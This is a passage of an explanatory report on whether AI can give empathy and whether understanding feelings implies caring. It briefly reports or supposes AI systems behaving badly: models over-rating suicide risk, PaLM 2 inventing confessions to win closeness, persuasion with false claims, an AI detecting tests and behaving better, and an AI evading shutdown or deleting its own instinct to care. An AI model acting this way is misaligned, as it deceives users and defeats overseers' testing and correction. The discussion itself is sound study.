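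The researchers trained a warm manner, which is easier to imitate than the judgement to know when comfort helps, so their results don't show that emotional intelligence makes a model inaccurate. A good nurse can tell a scared man that she understands his worry, but that coughing won't save him and he needs an ambulance. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, though it's an open question whether this would work. They also note that commercial developers may use more sophisticated training. All five models in the study date from 2024, so the effect in current products could be smaller.

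The result weakens the case for using empathy ratings as a measure of good support. Phrases that make a reply sound warm are easy to reward, and Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem in the experiment described earlier, when small models learned to please simulated people. Patients may not notice when an answer is flawed. In a study described by Richter and colleagues, patients gave high ratings even to the few ChatGPT answers that doctors considered potentially harmful. However, the doctors also judged ChatGPT's answers to be more accurate overall than the human experts' answers, and less often harmful. This suggests that a model can be both warm and accurate, at least when it hasn't been trained to prioritize warmth.

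### Long conversations, voice and crises

Evidence is weakest for the situations in which emotional support matters most. People usually need support over weeks or months, but Richter and colleagues found no study of AI in health care that followed patients over time. One study they reviewed compared ChatGPT with specialists on questions about inflammatory bowel disease. ChatGPT and the specialists scored about the same on empathy overall (3.98 and 3.95 out of 5), but raters found ChatGPT less empathetic and worse in general in the excerpts where doctor and patient had exchanged several messages.

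Lubrano and colleagues also found signs of decline within single conversations. The models' accuracy at describing what a reply had done fell from 86.6% in the first third of a conversation to 83.2% in the last third. A drop this small would hardly matter in one chat. It is unknown whether such errors build up over a year of nightly conversations, or whether a chatbot that remembers the whole year would come to understand its user better than a new acquaintance could.

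Howcroft and colleagues found no studies that compared voice-based AI with health professionals, although about a quarter of British GP appointments take place by telephone. In one trial they reviewed, patients at a hospital reception desk heard a chatbot's answers as speech, but the raters judged only the transcripts. The Gemini models that Piterman and colleagues tested were about as good as people at recognising emotion from tone of voice. On a phone call, an AI would also need to speak in a suitable tone and know when to stay quiet while someone cries.

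In a crisis, a model must judge how much danger someone is in before it can choose a suitable reply. FACET tests this with 60 descriptions of people at risk of suicide, which models must place on a five-level scale from passive thoughts to an attempt or preparations for one. One description is of a 15-year-old who has written a note about disappearing but has also just invited classmates to a basketball game. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right level 77% of the time in Chinese and 72% in English, while GLM-4.5 did so 34% of the time in Chinese.

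Most of the models tended to overestimate the danger when the signs conflicted. Several gave a raised risk rating to a user who was fed up with work but looking forward to a holiday. Overestimating is usually safer than missing a real emergency, but someone who vents about his boss and receives a list of crisis lines may not open up again. The models also only had to rate the risk, so the test doesn't show whether they would keep a suicidal person talking, ask directly about a plan or persuade them to call someone.

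Lubrano and colleagues cite research in which models responded unreliably to people with suicidal thoughts and sometimes made matters worse. They also cite a survey in which about 13% of American adolescents and young adults, and 22% of those aged 18 to 21, had used language models for mental health advice. Many people therefore already rely on these systems in situations that blind ratings of single replies don't test.

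## Can a machine that feels nothing give empathy?

A chatbot's reply may comfort a grieving man, but many people would deny that it gave him empathy. Their reasoning usually goes like this:

1. To empathise with someone, one must share that person's feeling.
2. AI feels nothing.
3. So AI can't empathise with anyone, and can only imitate people who do.

People have argued about this almost since the first chatbots. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that could imitate a psychotherapist by rephrasing what people typed as questions. He was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he objected to plans for automated therapy because he thought a helper had to take part in the other person's experience of the problem.

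Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology, later held that simulated intelligence may be intelligence, but simulated emotion can't be emotion (reported in Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, 2021). On her view, AI could surpass people at reasoning and still have no empathy.

### Does empathy require a shared feeling?

Affective empathy requires a feeling, but cognitive empathy doesn't. The psychologist Mark Davis, quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, complains, "Everybody comes up with a definition, but nobody agrees." He and his co-authors want researchers to name the process they mean.

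*Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* points out that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. Requiring AI to feel something would therefore hold it to a stricter standard than doctors usually face. But patients may want more from a doctor than this definition requires.

Montemayor and colleagues make the best-known case that AI faces obstacles to empathy that no technical progress could remove. They limit their argument to medicine, where they call empathic AI "impossible, immoral, or both". For them, clinical empathy means imagining what a moment is like for a particular patient, guided by emotion. When a doctor tells a woman that she has cancer, the doctor's emotional response directs attention to what matters most to this patient, perhaps her job or her daughter's wedding, rather than to how people in general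 take such news.

They describe three benefits of this kind of attention:

- Patients reveal more. Someone may mention anxiously that her headache kept coming back, and explain why it worries her only if the doctor seems to register the anxiety.
- Patients are more likely to follow advice. They ignore about half of medical recommendations, and trust in the doctor is the best predictor of whether they comply. That trust depends heavily on whether the doctor seems worried when they describe something worrying.
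- Patients cope better with bad news. Those who sensed empathy when they heard a cancer diagnosis sought treatment and support more actively.

In reply to an objection, Montemayor and colleagues write that the patient needs to have feelings, but the doctor giving empathy may not need to. The doctor does need to follow the patient's changing emotions closely and intend to help. They think AI lacks the motives and independence this requires, so any help it gives is accidental. They add that even a conscious machine made of chips would lack the right motivation.

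This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their paper, which bases empathy on biological resonance with another person's emotions. "Accidental" also seems too strong. A smoke alarm doesn't intend to help anyone, but it doesn't wake a family by accident. If engineers trained and tested a system until it followed patients' emotions reliably, its help wouldn't be accidental either.

The three benefits that Montemayor and colleagues describe also depend on what the patient perceives. A patient who felt that a machine was paying close attention to her headache might tell it more, too. Montemayor and colleagues reply that she would either be deceived or know that she was talking to a machine, and they don't expect the same benefits if she knew. They admit that research would have to confirm this.

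Their ethical objection is harder to answer. They would accept a chatbot as a "smart journal" that helped people reflect on their feelings. But they argue that calling it empathic would lower what patients expect of health services, which are already under pressure to pay for fewer hours of human care. Those lower expectations would be a reason for caution even if the chatbot worked well.

### Does AI feel nothing?

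Many writers treat it as obvious that machines feel nothing. The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024), in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, writes that an AI tool is "dark inside". This is a reasonable starting assumption about today's language models, because they have no bodies that can be hurt and their sympathetic words are poor evidence of feeling.

However, nobody has shown that machines feel nothing. Functionalists think that a system organised in the right way would have feelings, whatever it was made of. In one argument for this view, a surgeon replaces a grieving woman's brain cells one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. Her behaviour would never change, and it is hard to say which chip would end her grief. If none did, grief wouldn't require living cells.

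The philosopher Ned Block offered a counterexample to functionalism. Suppose the people of a very large country passed messages by radio so that together they copied the organisation of a single brain. Functionalism seems to imply that the country itself could then feel grief, apart from anything its citizens felt. Many people find that absurd, though a functionalist can reply that brain cells passing signals to one another would seem just as unlikely to produce feelings if we didn't already know that brains do.

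In her slogan, Turkle assumes an answer to this dispute. Functionalists think simulating emotion is more like simulating addition, which really does add the numbers, than simulating a storm, which doesn't make anyone wet. Their opponents think it is more like simulating a storm.

Functionalism doesn't imply that ChatGPT or Claude feels anything, because it leaves open what kind of organisation a system needs in order to feel. Researchers have found emotion-related patterns in language models that serve some of the functions of emotions. It is unsettled whether that is enough for feeling, or whether any AI feels anything.

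Even a machine with feelings might lack affective empathy, which means sharing what another person feels. Such a chatbot might, for example, feel only boredom while a man described his divorce.

### What recipients gain

Some researchers think that whether a machine feels anything matters less than how it affects the person who needs support. In *In praise of empathic AI* (2024), Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues decline to debate whether AI can really be empathic. They had disagreed about the value of human empathy, and one of them, Paul Bloom, wrote the book *Against Empathy*. But they agree that expressions of empathy can make people feel understood and cared for, even when they come from a machine.

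There is evidence that people often tell a virtual agent more than they would tell a person, because they are less afraid of being judged. In a separate study, confiding in a chatbot left people feeling as good as confiding in a person did.

Human empathy also has serious limits. People get tired of empathising, avoid doing it for strangers and favour members of their own group. They may also treat others unfairly to benefit someone they feel for, like a manager who gives the best shifts to the employee whose troubles he knows about. Inzlicht and colleagues saw none of these failings when they tried ChatGPT. A few informal conversations can't show that it is free of bias, but the claim that it doesn't get tired is more secure. A woman who can't sleep at two in the morning may have nobody else to talk to, and a chatbot can respond at that hour without getting tired or annoyed.

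They also see several risks. People who get used to tireless sympathy may find their friends' limited patience disappointing, and people who leave comforting others to machines may get worse at it. A chatbot could also encourage a user who wants to exploit his partner, or use people's attachment to it to benefit its maker.

The psychologist Mark Thornton, interviewed by the Association for Psychological Science, calls AI's replies "a synthesis of human empathy" because a language model combines the ways in which countless people have comforted one another. He compares the replies to the average of many guesses about a cow's weight, which is usually closer to the truth than most of the individual guesses. This may explain why the replies sound good to so many people. It doesn't show that the model lacks skill, because people also learn what to say at a funeral by hearing what others say.

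### Empathy that costs something

The psychologist Anat Perry thinks empathy is valuable partly because it takes effort and the person giving it could have spent that effort on someone else. As Tagesson and Stenseke (2024) explain in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, her article *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023) gives two reasons why people lose interest in an empathic reply once they learn that AI wrote it. They no longer believe that anyone shares their pain or joy, and the reply no longer shows that they matter to someone, since the AI put no time or emotion into it.

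*Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (Rubin, Arnon, Perry and colleagues, 2024) argues that people have limited time and emotional energy, so they tend to save their empathy for those they are close to. When a man drives for an hour to sit with a friend whose mother has died, she learns that he values her enough to give up an evening. A chatbot's reply wouldn't show her that, because it would respond with the same enthusiasm to anyone.

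In a later article, *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), Perry adds that empathy helps people to predict how a relationship will go. The evening in the kitchen also suggests to his friend that he will come when she is ill next year. If he instead sends her a beautiful message that a chatbot wrote, she learns less about what he will do. Perry's conference talk, *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (2026), summarises experiments in which the effort people thought someone had made strongly predicted empathy, trust and support.

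The philosophers Tagesson and Stenseke reply that a recipient's attitude can't be all that makes empathy valuable. A mother's empathy for her son doesn't become worthless because he refuses to believe in it. Attitudes can also change. In one experiment they cite, people led to believe an AI had caring motives found it more empathetic than other participants did.

Tagesson and Stenseke also doubt that empathy has to be scarce. In another experiment, people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic and were more likely to hug a member of another group. Tagesson and Stenseke doubt that the people who were hugged would have valued the hug less for that reason. This doesn't quite answer Perry, because people who believe their empathy is unlimited still have limited time to give.

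Their better suggestion is an AI devoted to one user, whom it would treat as more important than anyone else. That would answer the complaint that a chatbot responds to everyone alike. But a company could run a million copies, each devoted to a different person, and none would have given anything up. Whether people would care is an empirical question.

### The same kind of reply with different labels

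Matan Rubin, Perry and others ran nine studies with more than 6,000 participants from several countries to test how much the source of empathy matters, and published the results in Nature Human Behaviour in 2025. In the basic design, as described in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, participants wrote about an emotional experience and received a reply written by AI. The researchers told half of them that the reply came from another person. According to Hebrew University's *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), participants rated the replies as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they believed a person had written them.

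The researchers also varied the kind of reply the AI wrote. When a reply only expressed understanding of the participant's feelings, the label made almost no difference to the ratings. When it expressed shared feeling or concern, participants found it more empathic if they thought a person had written it. This fits Perry's account. People seem willing to believe that a machine has understood them, but expressions of shared feeling or concern mean less to them if they think the writer feels nothing.

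Because AI wrote all the replies, these comparisons can't show whether people write better ones. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes an experiment that varied the writer and the label separately. Participants described a complex situation they were dealing with, and AI's replies made them feel more heard and better understood than human replies did. They rated a reply lower if it was labeled as AI, whoever had written it.

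So AI can have an advantage in writing empathetic messages, but people can value the messages less when they know AI wrote them. This doesn't always cancel the advantage. In the experiments by Ovsyannikova and colleagues described in the previous section, raters still scored AI's messages higher when they knew the source. But those raters were judging messages to other people, and it is easier to admire a machine's message of comfort when it is meant for someone else.

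People can also value human replies less when they suspect that AI was involved. Wenger and colleagues describe another experiment in which participants found a supposedly human reply less empathetic the more they believed that its author had edited it with AI. As more people write with AI, a friend who chose every word himself may have trouble proving it.

### Which source do people choose?

Outside a laboratory, people usually know whether they are talking to a machine and can decide whether to do so. Wenger and colleagues therefore let participants choose between a human and an AI. In their first study, 152 people imagined themselves in 20 painful situations, such as arriving to tell their father how much they loved him and finding that he had died in his sleep. For each situation, they picked from a deck of cards marked "HUMAN" or "AI", received a reply that really came from that source,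 and rated it.

Student assistants wrote the human replies in the first two studies. The third study used replies chosen for their quality, some of them written by trained crisis responders. In the fourth, participants asked for support with situations from their own lives. An earlier version of the paper, *The AI Empathy Choice Paradox*, reports 691 participants in total.

Across the four studies, people chose the human source 57% to 62% of the time. *The AI empathy paradox*, a short article about the research, calls this a wide margin, though people still chose the AI about four times in ten. Some of those choices may reflect curiosity, since participants in the first three studies chose many times and could easily try both decks.

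When participants did choose AI, they rated its replies as better and said they felt more heard. People rated only the replies they had chosen, so AI's ratings may come disproportionately from those who like AI. Still, the result suggests that people who avoid AI can miss replies they would have found more comforting.

The participants also thought that more effort had gone into AI's replies, which is a problem for Perry's theory. If people discount AI because its empathy takes no effort, they shouldn't think it worked harder. The participants may have been judging how much care the text seemed to show rather than the writer's actual effort, since a long, detailed reply looks like hard work even when a machine produced it in seconds.

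The 2025 experiments by Rubin's team tested the preference by letting participants choose between an immediate reply from an AI and waiting for a person. Many were willing to wait a substantial time, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, because they expected a person to understand them better, share their feelings, care more and make them less lonely. Some waited for a person to read what they had written without replying, so they couldn't have been waiting for a better-written response.

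### Closeness to a hidden machine

In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (2026), Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues tested whether people could begin to form a relationship with an AI. Each of 492 university students took turns answering eight questions with an unseen partner, a method psychologists use to make strangers feel close quickly. Either real students or PaLM 2, a Google language model playing invented students, had written the partner's answers in advance. Participants then showed how close they felt by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, which ranged from barely close to almost completely overlapping.

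In the first study, all 322 participants believed that their partner was human. The table shows their average closeness on the nine-point scale.

| Type of conversation | Human answers | AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Small talk | 4.33 | 3.82 |
| Personal questions | 3.85 | 4.48 |

The difference in small talk could easily be due to chance. On personal questions, the AI's lead was statistically significant but modest, at about a third of a standard deviation. Kleinert and colleagues had predicted the opposite, since people are supposed to have their greatest advantage in emotional conversation.

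The AI seems to have done better by confiding more. Its answers contained more words about the self, emotions and other people, and participants felt closer to partners who used more such words. But PaLM 2 had made up the students and everything they confided. A person who won a stranger's trust with made-up confessions would be using a con man's skill, and the stranger would usually lose any affection for them after learning the truth.

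In the second study, the researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI. These participants felt less close to their partner and wrote shorter answers, but their closeness still grew by about 1.0 point during the conversation, compared with 1.2 points for those who thought their partner was human. Among people who believed they were talking to an AI, closeness grew by almost exactly the same amount whether the answers came from PaLM 2 or from a real student.

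The exchanges were brief, the participants were healthy young adults, and the partner never responded to anything they said. The experiment measured first impressions, so it can't show whether people would want such a partner after a month. The model is also old, and current ones may engage people better.

### A missing skill or a different wish

Two conclusions are easy to confuse. One is that AI lacks a skill, such as working out what someone feels or finding words that help. The other is that people want something from one another that isn't a skill, such as shared experience, time given up for them, or knowing that somebody chose them.

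Only a missing skill counts against AI's intelligence. When participants rate a reply lower because it is labeled as AI, they haven't found a mistake in it, since the reply is equally perceptive under either label. Similarly, a widow may want to hear from her husband's brother because he loved the same man. A stranger couldn't take his place, however perceptive, but that wouldn't make the stranger unintelligent.

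A useful test of an objection to machine empathy is whether a more capable machine would resolve it. If a chatbot mistakes shame for anger, a better model could fix the problem. But a man who wants his wife to notice that he is unhappy doesn't get what he wants from a machine that notices sooner. Similarly, computers have been stronger than the best human chess players for decades, yet people still follow human tournaments because of what they enjoy watching, not because computers play badly.

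But the preference for people is partly about skill, since some of those who waited for a human expected to be better understood. Researchers can test that expectation by comparing how accurately people and AI read the same person. However, the label made little difference to replies that expressed only understanding, so doubts about AI's understanding probably explain less of the preference than the wish for shared feeling and care.

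What people want can still affect how well AI does a job. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) distinguishes tasks that need only practical help from therapy and the treatment of long-term illness, in which patients may do better if they feel truly cared for. A patient who thinks no one is listening may say less, as the students did when they believed their partner was an AI, and the treatment may suffer. But a patient who is ashamed may say more to a machine. An AI therapist's results and the demand for human workers therefore both depend on patients' attitudes as well as the AI's ability.

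Patients may also be owed mutual recognition, whether or not it improves results. *The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, argues that patients can rightly expect this recognition from whoever treats them, and that it is more basic than empathy. If so, replacing a doctor with a chatbot could wrong a patient even if the chatbot understood her better. This objection is about how people should treat one another, so it couldn't be resolved by an intelligence test.

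Vallor asks how AI could be "superhuman" just because it solves problems faster, if it has no empathy, moral intelligence or capacity for conscious self-reflection. This is a good objection to the word "superhuman", because a human being is more than a set of abilities. It is a weaker objection to the claim that AI could surpass most human intelligence, except where the qualities she lists involve something AI can't do.

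AI should be able to tell when someone needs another person. A woman who has talked to a chatbot every night since her mother died may get more from one clumsy phone call with her sister. If the chatbot can't recognize this, that is a failure of emotional intelligence, whether or not it feels anything.

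## Would an AI that understands feelings also care about people?

An AI could understand people's feelings very well and not care about them at all. Understanding is an ability that can serve many motives, and caring is only one of them. A nurse who notices that a man is frightened may sit down to comfort him, while a blackmailer may use the same observation to demand more money.

### Intelligence and goals

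The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a general version of this argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a brilliant AI's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on an island.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. Understanding emotions is useful for almost any goal that involves people. If an AI whose only goal was to count grains of sand needed a minister to close the beaches, it would have a reason to learn what flatters him and what he fears. A capable AI might therefore become good at reading emotions whether or not it cared about anyone.

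Some philosophers think that moral truths motivate anyone who fully grasps them. On that view, an AI that fully understood a child's suffering would want to relieve it. The forum post *the domain of orthogonality* argues that this would rule out a large part of Bostrom's graph. Bostrom cites David Hume's view that a belief can't move anyone to act without a desire. He adds that his thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong, because a strong enough desire might override the moral belief, or a superb planner might lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral truths.

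Bostrom borrows an example from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on Tuesdays. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan brilliantly. Bostrom's reply makes the thesis easier to defend by leaving wisdom out of the definition of intelligence. That seems fair when the question is what a machine might do, since planning skill is enough to make it powerful.

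The political scientist Majid Rafizadeh, writing in Arab News, suggests that very high intelligence may make kindness more likely. He says the most intelligent people he meets tend to be among the kindest, and he thinks a superintelligent system might find cruelty inefficient. But he says he isn't using the usual definition of intelligence, so his observation may partly reflect his definition. Efficiency is also a weak reason for kindness, because a system that was kind only for that reason would be cruel when cruelty was more efficient.

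The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, so it doesn't imply that an uncaring AI is likely. Developers train language models on human writing and then reward them for being helpful, which makes some goals more likely than others. But Bostrom warns that his thesis doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligent AI goals that respect people.

### The comparison with psychopathy

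People often describe psychopaths as reading others accurately while feeling nothing for them. *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, a University of Southern California article by Crable, applies this description to AI. Developers teach models to predict emotions and produce sympathetic replies, much as some sociopaths learn to react to feelings they don't share.

Research on psychopathy only partly supports this picture. *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* describes a common theory that psychopaths have normal cognitive empathy but lack affective empathy, which would explain how they can charm and manipulate people. *Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions* traces the idea to early accounts of an "emotion paradox", in which someone understands emotional information but doesn't use it to guide his behaviour.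 In *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates' Cognitive Empathy*, prisoners' scores at judging emotions from photographs of eyes had almost no correlation with how psychopathic they were (0.09).

However, the paper on empathy deficits also cites two meta-analyses that found problems with both kinds of empathy, and the problems were only slightly larger for affective empathy. *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* cites work by Larsen and colleagues that found no consistent deficits. *Cold hearts and dark minds* (Shukla and Upadhyay, 2025) pooled 14 studies with 5,328 participants and found that people with more psychopathic traits tended to have less affective empathy. People high in Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others, also tended to have less affective empathy (a correlation of −0.29) and very slightly less cognitive empathy (−0.09). So there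 is little sign that manipulative people are unusually good at reading others.

Even if the classic picture were right, a machine would differ from a psychopath. Crable points out that human sociopaths fear consequences for themselves, but an AI may have no fear of pain or death to restrain it. Threatening to shut it down might only encourage it to avoid detection.

But a psychopath also has human desires, such as for money, status or excitement. Bostrom warns against assuming that machines share human drives, and this applies to cruel drives as much as to kind ones. A machine that doesn't care about people has no grudge against them either. It becomes dangerous when its goal conflicts with their welfare.

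A chatbot's character is also much easier to change than a person's. Roshni Lulla, a psychology student at the university, found that a little prompting could make chatbots adopt psychopathic, narcissistic or Machiavellian personas. Strongly kind prompts made them roughly neutral. She also describes a model that began making racist remarks and talking about killing people after being told that Paris was the capital of Germany. Kind behaviour that can disappear this easily is weak evidence of a lasting motive to be kind.

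### Persuasion without concern

AI can already influence people better than many experts can, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human who argued for it, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

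| Human persuaders | Preparation | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | none | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | about 3 hours of practice | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | about 8 hours of paid research | 4.6 points |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | practice with the AI that had beaten them | 4.1 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | the issues a week in advance | 5.9 points |

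In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed against 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence.

Participants also rated Claude as more empathetic than the canvassers. But the experiments on policy suggest that the AI systems' advantage came from writing more, and faster, rather than from understanding people better. They wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54, and the number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far people changed their minds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Human persuaders who relied on stories, shared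 values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts. The researchers didn't repeat the speed test with donations, so empathy could have mattered more there.

The results don't show that the AI cared about anyone. The researchers chose the charity and told Claude to explain what a donation could achieve. Claude could have followed that instruction without caring about the children or wanting to exploit the donors. Researchers could test for concern by having a participant mention that she is behind on her rent and seeing whether the AI stops asking for money.

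An AI that cared about people might also show it by being honest. False claims in these conversations were about as persuasive as true ones, and listeners could hardly tell them apart, so an AI rewarded only for changing minds would have little reason to be truthful. Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After four and a half months, they could detect no effect on a new decision about donating. But these conversations were between strangers and lasted about 15 minutes, and a chatbot that someone confides in every night might have a more lasting influence.

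### Giving a machine something to lose

If understanding doesn't produce concern, engineers may have to build concern in separately. *Preventing antisocial robots* (Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues, 2023) proposes basing artificial empathy on a machine's own vulnerability. Its co-authors include Damasio and Man, whose design for feeling machines appears in an earlier section. Damasio told Crable that an empathic AI must act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

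Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, studied a simple version of this question with two simulated animals. Each is either well fed or hungry, and only one has food, which it can eat or pass to its partner. The episode ends if either stays hungry for ten steps. The animal with food earns reward by reducing a penalty, which is about 3.0 when it is hungry and 0.05 when well fed.

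In one version of the experiment, the animal with food could see whether its partner was hungry, but its reward depended only on its own state. It rarely shared. In another, the researchers added half of the partner's penalty for hunger to the animal's own. When the animal was fed and its partner was hungry, its total penalty was 0.05 + 0.5 × 3.0 = 1.55, and passing the food reduced this to about 0.08. The animal learned to share often, even without seeing whether its partner was hungry. When it could see the partner's state, it learned to pass food when the partner needed it.

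The simulation clearly illustrates that recognizing a need isn't the same as wanting to meet it. It is much weaker evidence that a machine must be vulnerable in order to care. The simulated animal shared because the researchers had included its partner's welfare in its reward, and the same formula would work for a machine with no needs of its own. Vulnerability may even interfere with caring, since a machine that can be hurt has a reason to put itself first. In this simulation, the partner's hunger counted only half as much as the animal's own.

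An agent that shares another's distress can feel better either by helping or by no longer noticing the distress. The simulated animal had no way to ignore it, but a more capable machine might find one.

### Hinton's maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in August 2025 that developers should give AI "maternal instincts" so that it cares about people more than itself, as Egan reported in *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive superintelligent AI*. Hinton expects intelligent agents to seek survival and control, and he doesn't think people can keep much smarter machines submissive. The only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.

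A machine that could rewrite its own code might delete an instinct to care for people. Hinton responded to this worry at a festival in Tenerife in October 2026, according to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026). He said a mother may long to sleep while her baby cries, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer. Bostrom similarly argues that an agent usually has a reason to keep its final goal, because changing the goal would make the agent less likely to achieve it. An agent would have the same reason to keep a bad goal, so developers would need to get the instinct right before the machine became powerful.

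Hinton admits he doesn't know how to do this. He called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far" at a 2026 talk in Toronto, which BetaKit covered in *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother*. The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that human maternal instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms, as TechCentral.ie reports. This is a good reason to doubt that a machine could feel as a mother does, but for safety, a disposition that reliably protected people would be enough, whatever mechanism produced it.

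Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, tried to build a disposition to care about people in a very small simulated world, where a program can work on its own task or bring water to someone thirsty. If nothing in the program's objective or inputs depends on what happens to that person, Balogh proves, the program learns the same thing regardless of which outcomes count as harm, so care has to come from outside that objective.

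He therefore gives it a fixed definition of harm and a veto. The program learns to rate how acceptable each action is for other people, and it can't choose an action with a low rating if a better one is available. Merely shrinking the value of harmful actions isn't safe, because a harmful action worth 100 that kept a tenth of its value would still beat a harmless one worth 3. With the veto and other protections, the programs caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes.

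The guarantee covers only situations that fit Balogh's description of this small world, and only while the veto stays protected. He has no general result showing that the program would choose to keep the veto, as Hinton's argument requires. A veto that a system can't remove is closer to the control Hinton distrusts than to a mother's wish to protect her child.

Fei-Fei Li, another prominent AI researcher, rejects the aim itself. She told Egan that nobody should have to give up their dignity, and she wants AI that preserves human agency. A good mother decides when a toddler goes to bed and what he eats, but an adult could reasonably resent a machine that did the same, even if it loved him. An AI that cared about people would also have to respect choices it thought were bad for them.

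### Bloom's case against empathy

Maternal love is also partial, because a mother usually puts her own child before other people's. In his 2016 book *Against Empathy*, the psychologist Paul Bloom makes this complaint more broadly about affective empathy. He compares it to a spotlight that picks out one person, leaves everyone else in the dark, and tends to fall on people who are nearby, attractive or similar to oneself.

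Bloom describes an experiment by C. Daniel Batson and colleagues about a ten-year-old girl waiting for medical treatment. Participants who first imagined her feelings were more likely to move her ahead of children who needed treatment more. Bloom also cites a meta-analysis in which differences in empathy accounted for only about 1% of the variation in aggression. This further weakens the comparison between unfeeling machines and violent psychopaths.

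If Bloom is right, an AI that shared nobody's feelings might be fairer than a person at deciding who gets a hospital bed. It could follow a principle such as treating the most urgent case first, without favouring the patient whose story it had just heard. Its developers could also train it to value people's welfare in general.

Defenders of empathy can reply that principles don't cover every case. Jonas Kaplan, a psychologist who worked with Christov-Moore and Damasio, told Crable that a flexible AI will be able to do harmful things its designers didn't anticipate. Someone who cares about a patient may notice that a rule is about to hurt her, even if the people who wrote it never imagined her case. But that person only needs to understand her situation and want her to be well, not feel her pain. Bloom himself recommends compassion guided by reasoning, which keeps concern for others without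 shared feeling.

Researchers cannot easily tell whether training has produced concern or only the appearance of it. Hinton warns of a "Volkswagen effect", named after the carmaker that cheated on emissions tests, in which an AI detects that it is being tested and behaves better than usual. Researchers would need to check how a system treats people when it has no sign that it is being tested.

For safety, the most important kind of empathy for an AI to have is empathic concern, or a stable motive with the same effect. An AI without affective empathy could still treat people well. One without cognitive empathy could hurt people by mistake, and would be safer if it understood them better. But if an AI lacked concern, understanding people better could make it more dangerous, because it would be better at getting them to do what served its goals.

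## Do forecasts of human-level AI count social and emotional ability?

Most forecasts of human-level AI count social ability in some way, though some definitions give it almost no weight. The effect of a social weakness depends largely on how a definition combines abilities. The weakness could delay the forecast date by years if an AI has to match people at everything, but might not delay it at all if the AI only has to match them at most things.

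### One faculty in ten

In March 2026, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to measure how close AI is to AGI. Their paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divides general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of these building blocks.

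Social cognition has three parts:

- Social perception: interpreting cues such as facial expressions, tone of voice and body language.
- Theory of mind: working out what other people think and feel.
- Social skills: acting in line with social norms, which includes cooperating, negotiating, persuading and deceiving.

Suppose the woman who lost her job says "I'm fine" to an AI on a video call. The AI would need social perception to hear that her voice is flat, theory of mind to work out that she may be ashamed, and social skills to let her change the subject.

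The list covers cognitive empathy well but doesn't mention comforting people. It also includes persuasion and deception, which Burnell and colleagues say could be harmful in some contexts. Claude has already raised more money for charity than professional canvassers, so an AI might score highly on persuasion long before it was good at comforting hospital patients.

Burnell and colleagues look at what a system can do and ignore how it does it. An AI that recognised someone's shame and responded correctly would get the same score whether or not it felt anything, so affective empathy isn't required. Empathic concern isn't required either, so a skilled con man could score very highly on their version of social cognition. The researchers treat what a system tends to do, such as taking risks or acting on human values, as a separate matter that needs its own tests.

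One proposal for comparing AI with people is to give both the same tasks under the same conditions and report what percentage of people the AI beats on each faculty. The comparison group would be a representative sample of adults who finished upper secondary school (high school in the United States). An AI at the 50th percentile for social cognition would therefore be about as good with people as a typical adult with that education, though most people would expect more from a therapist.

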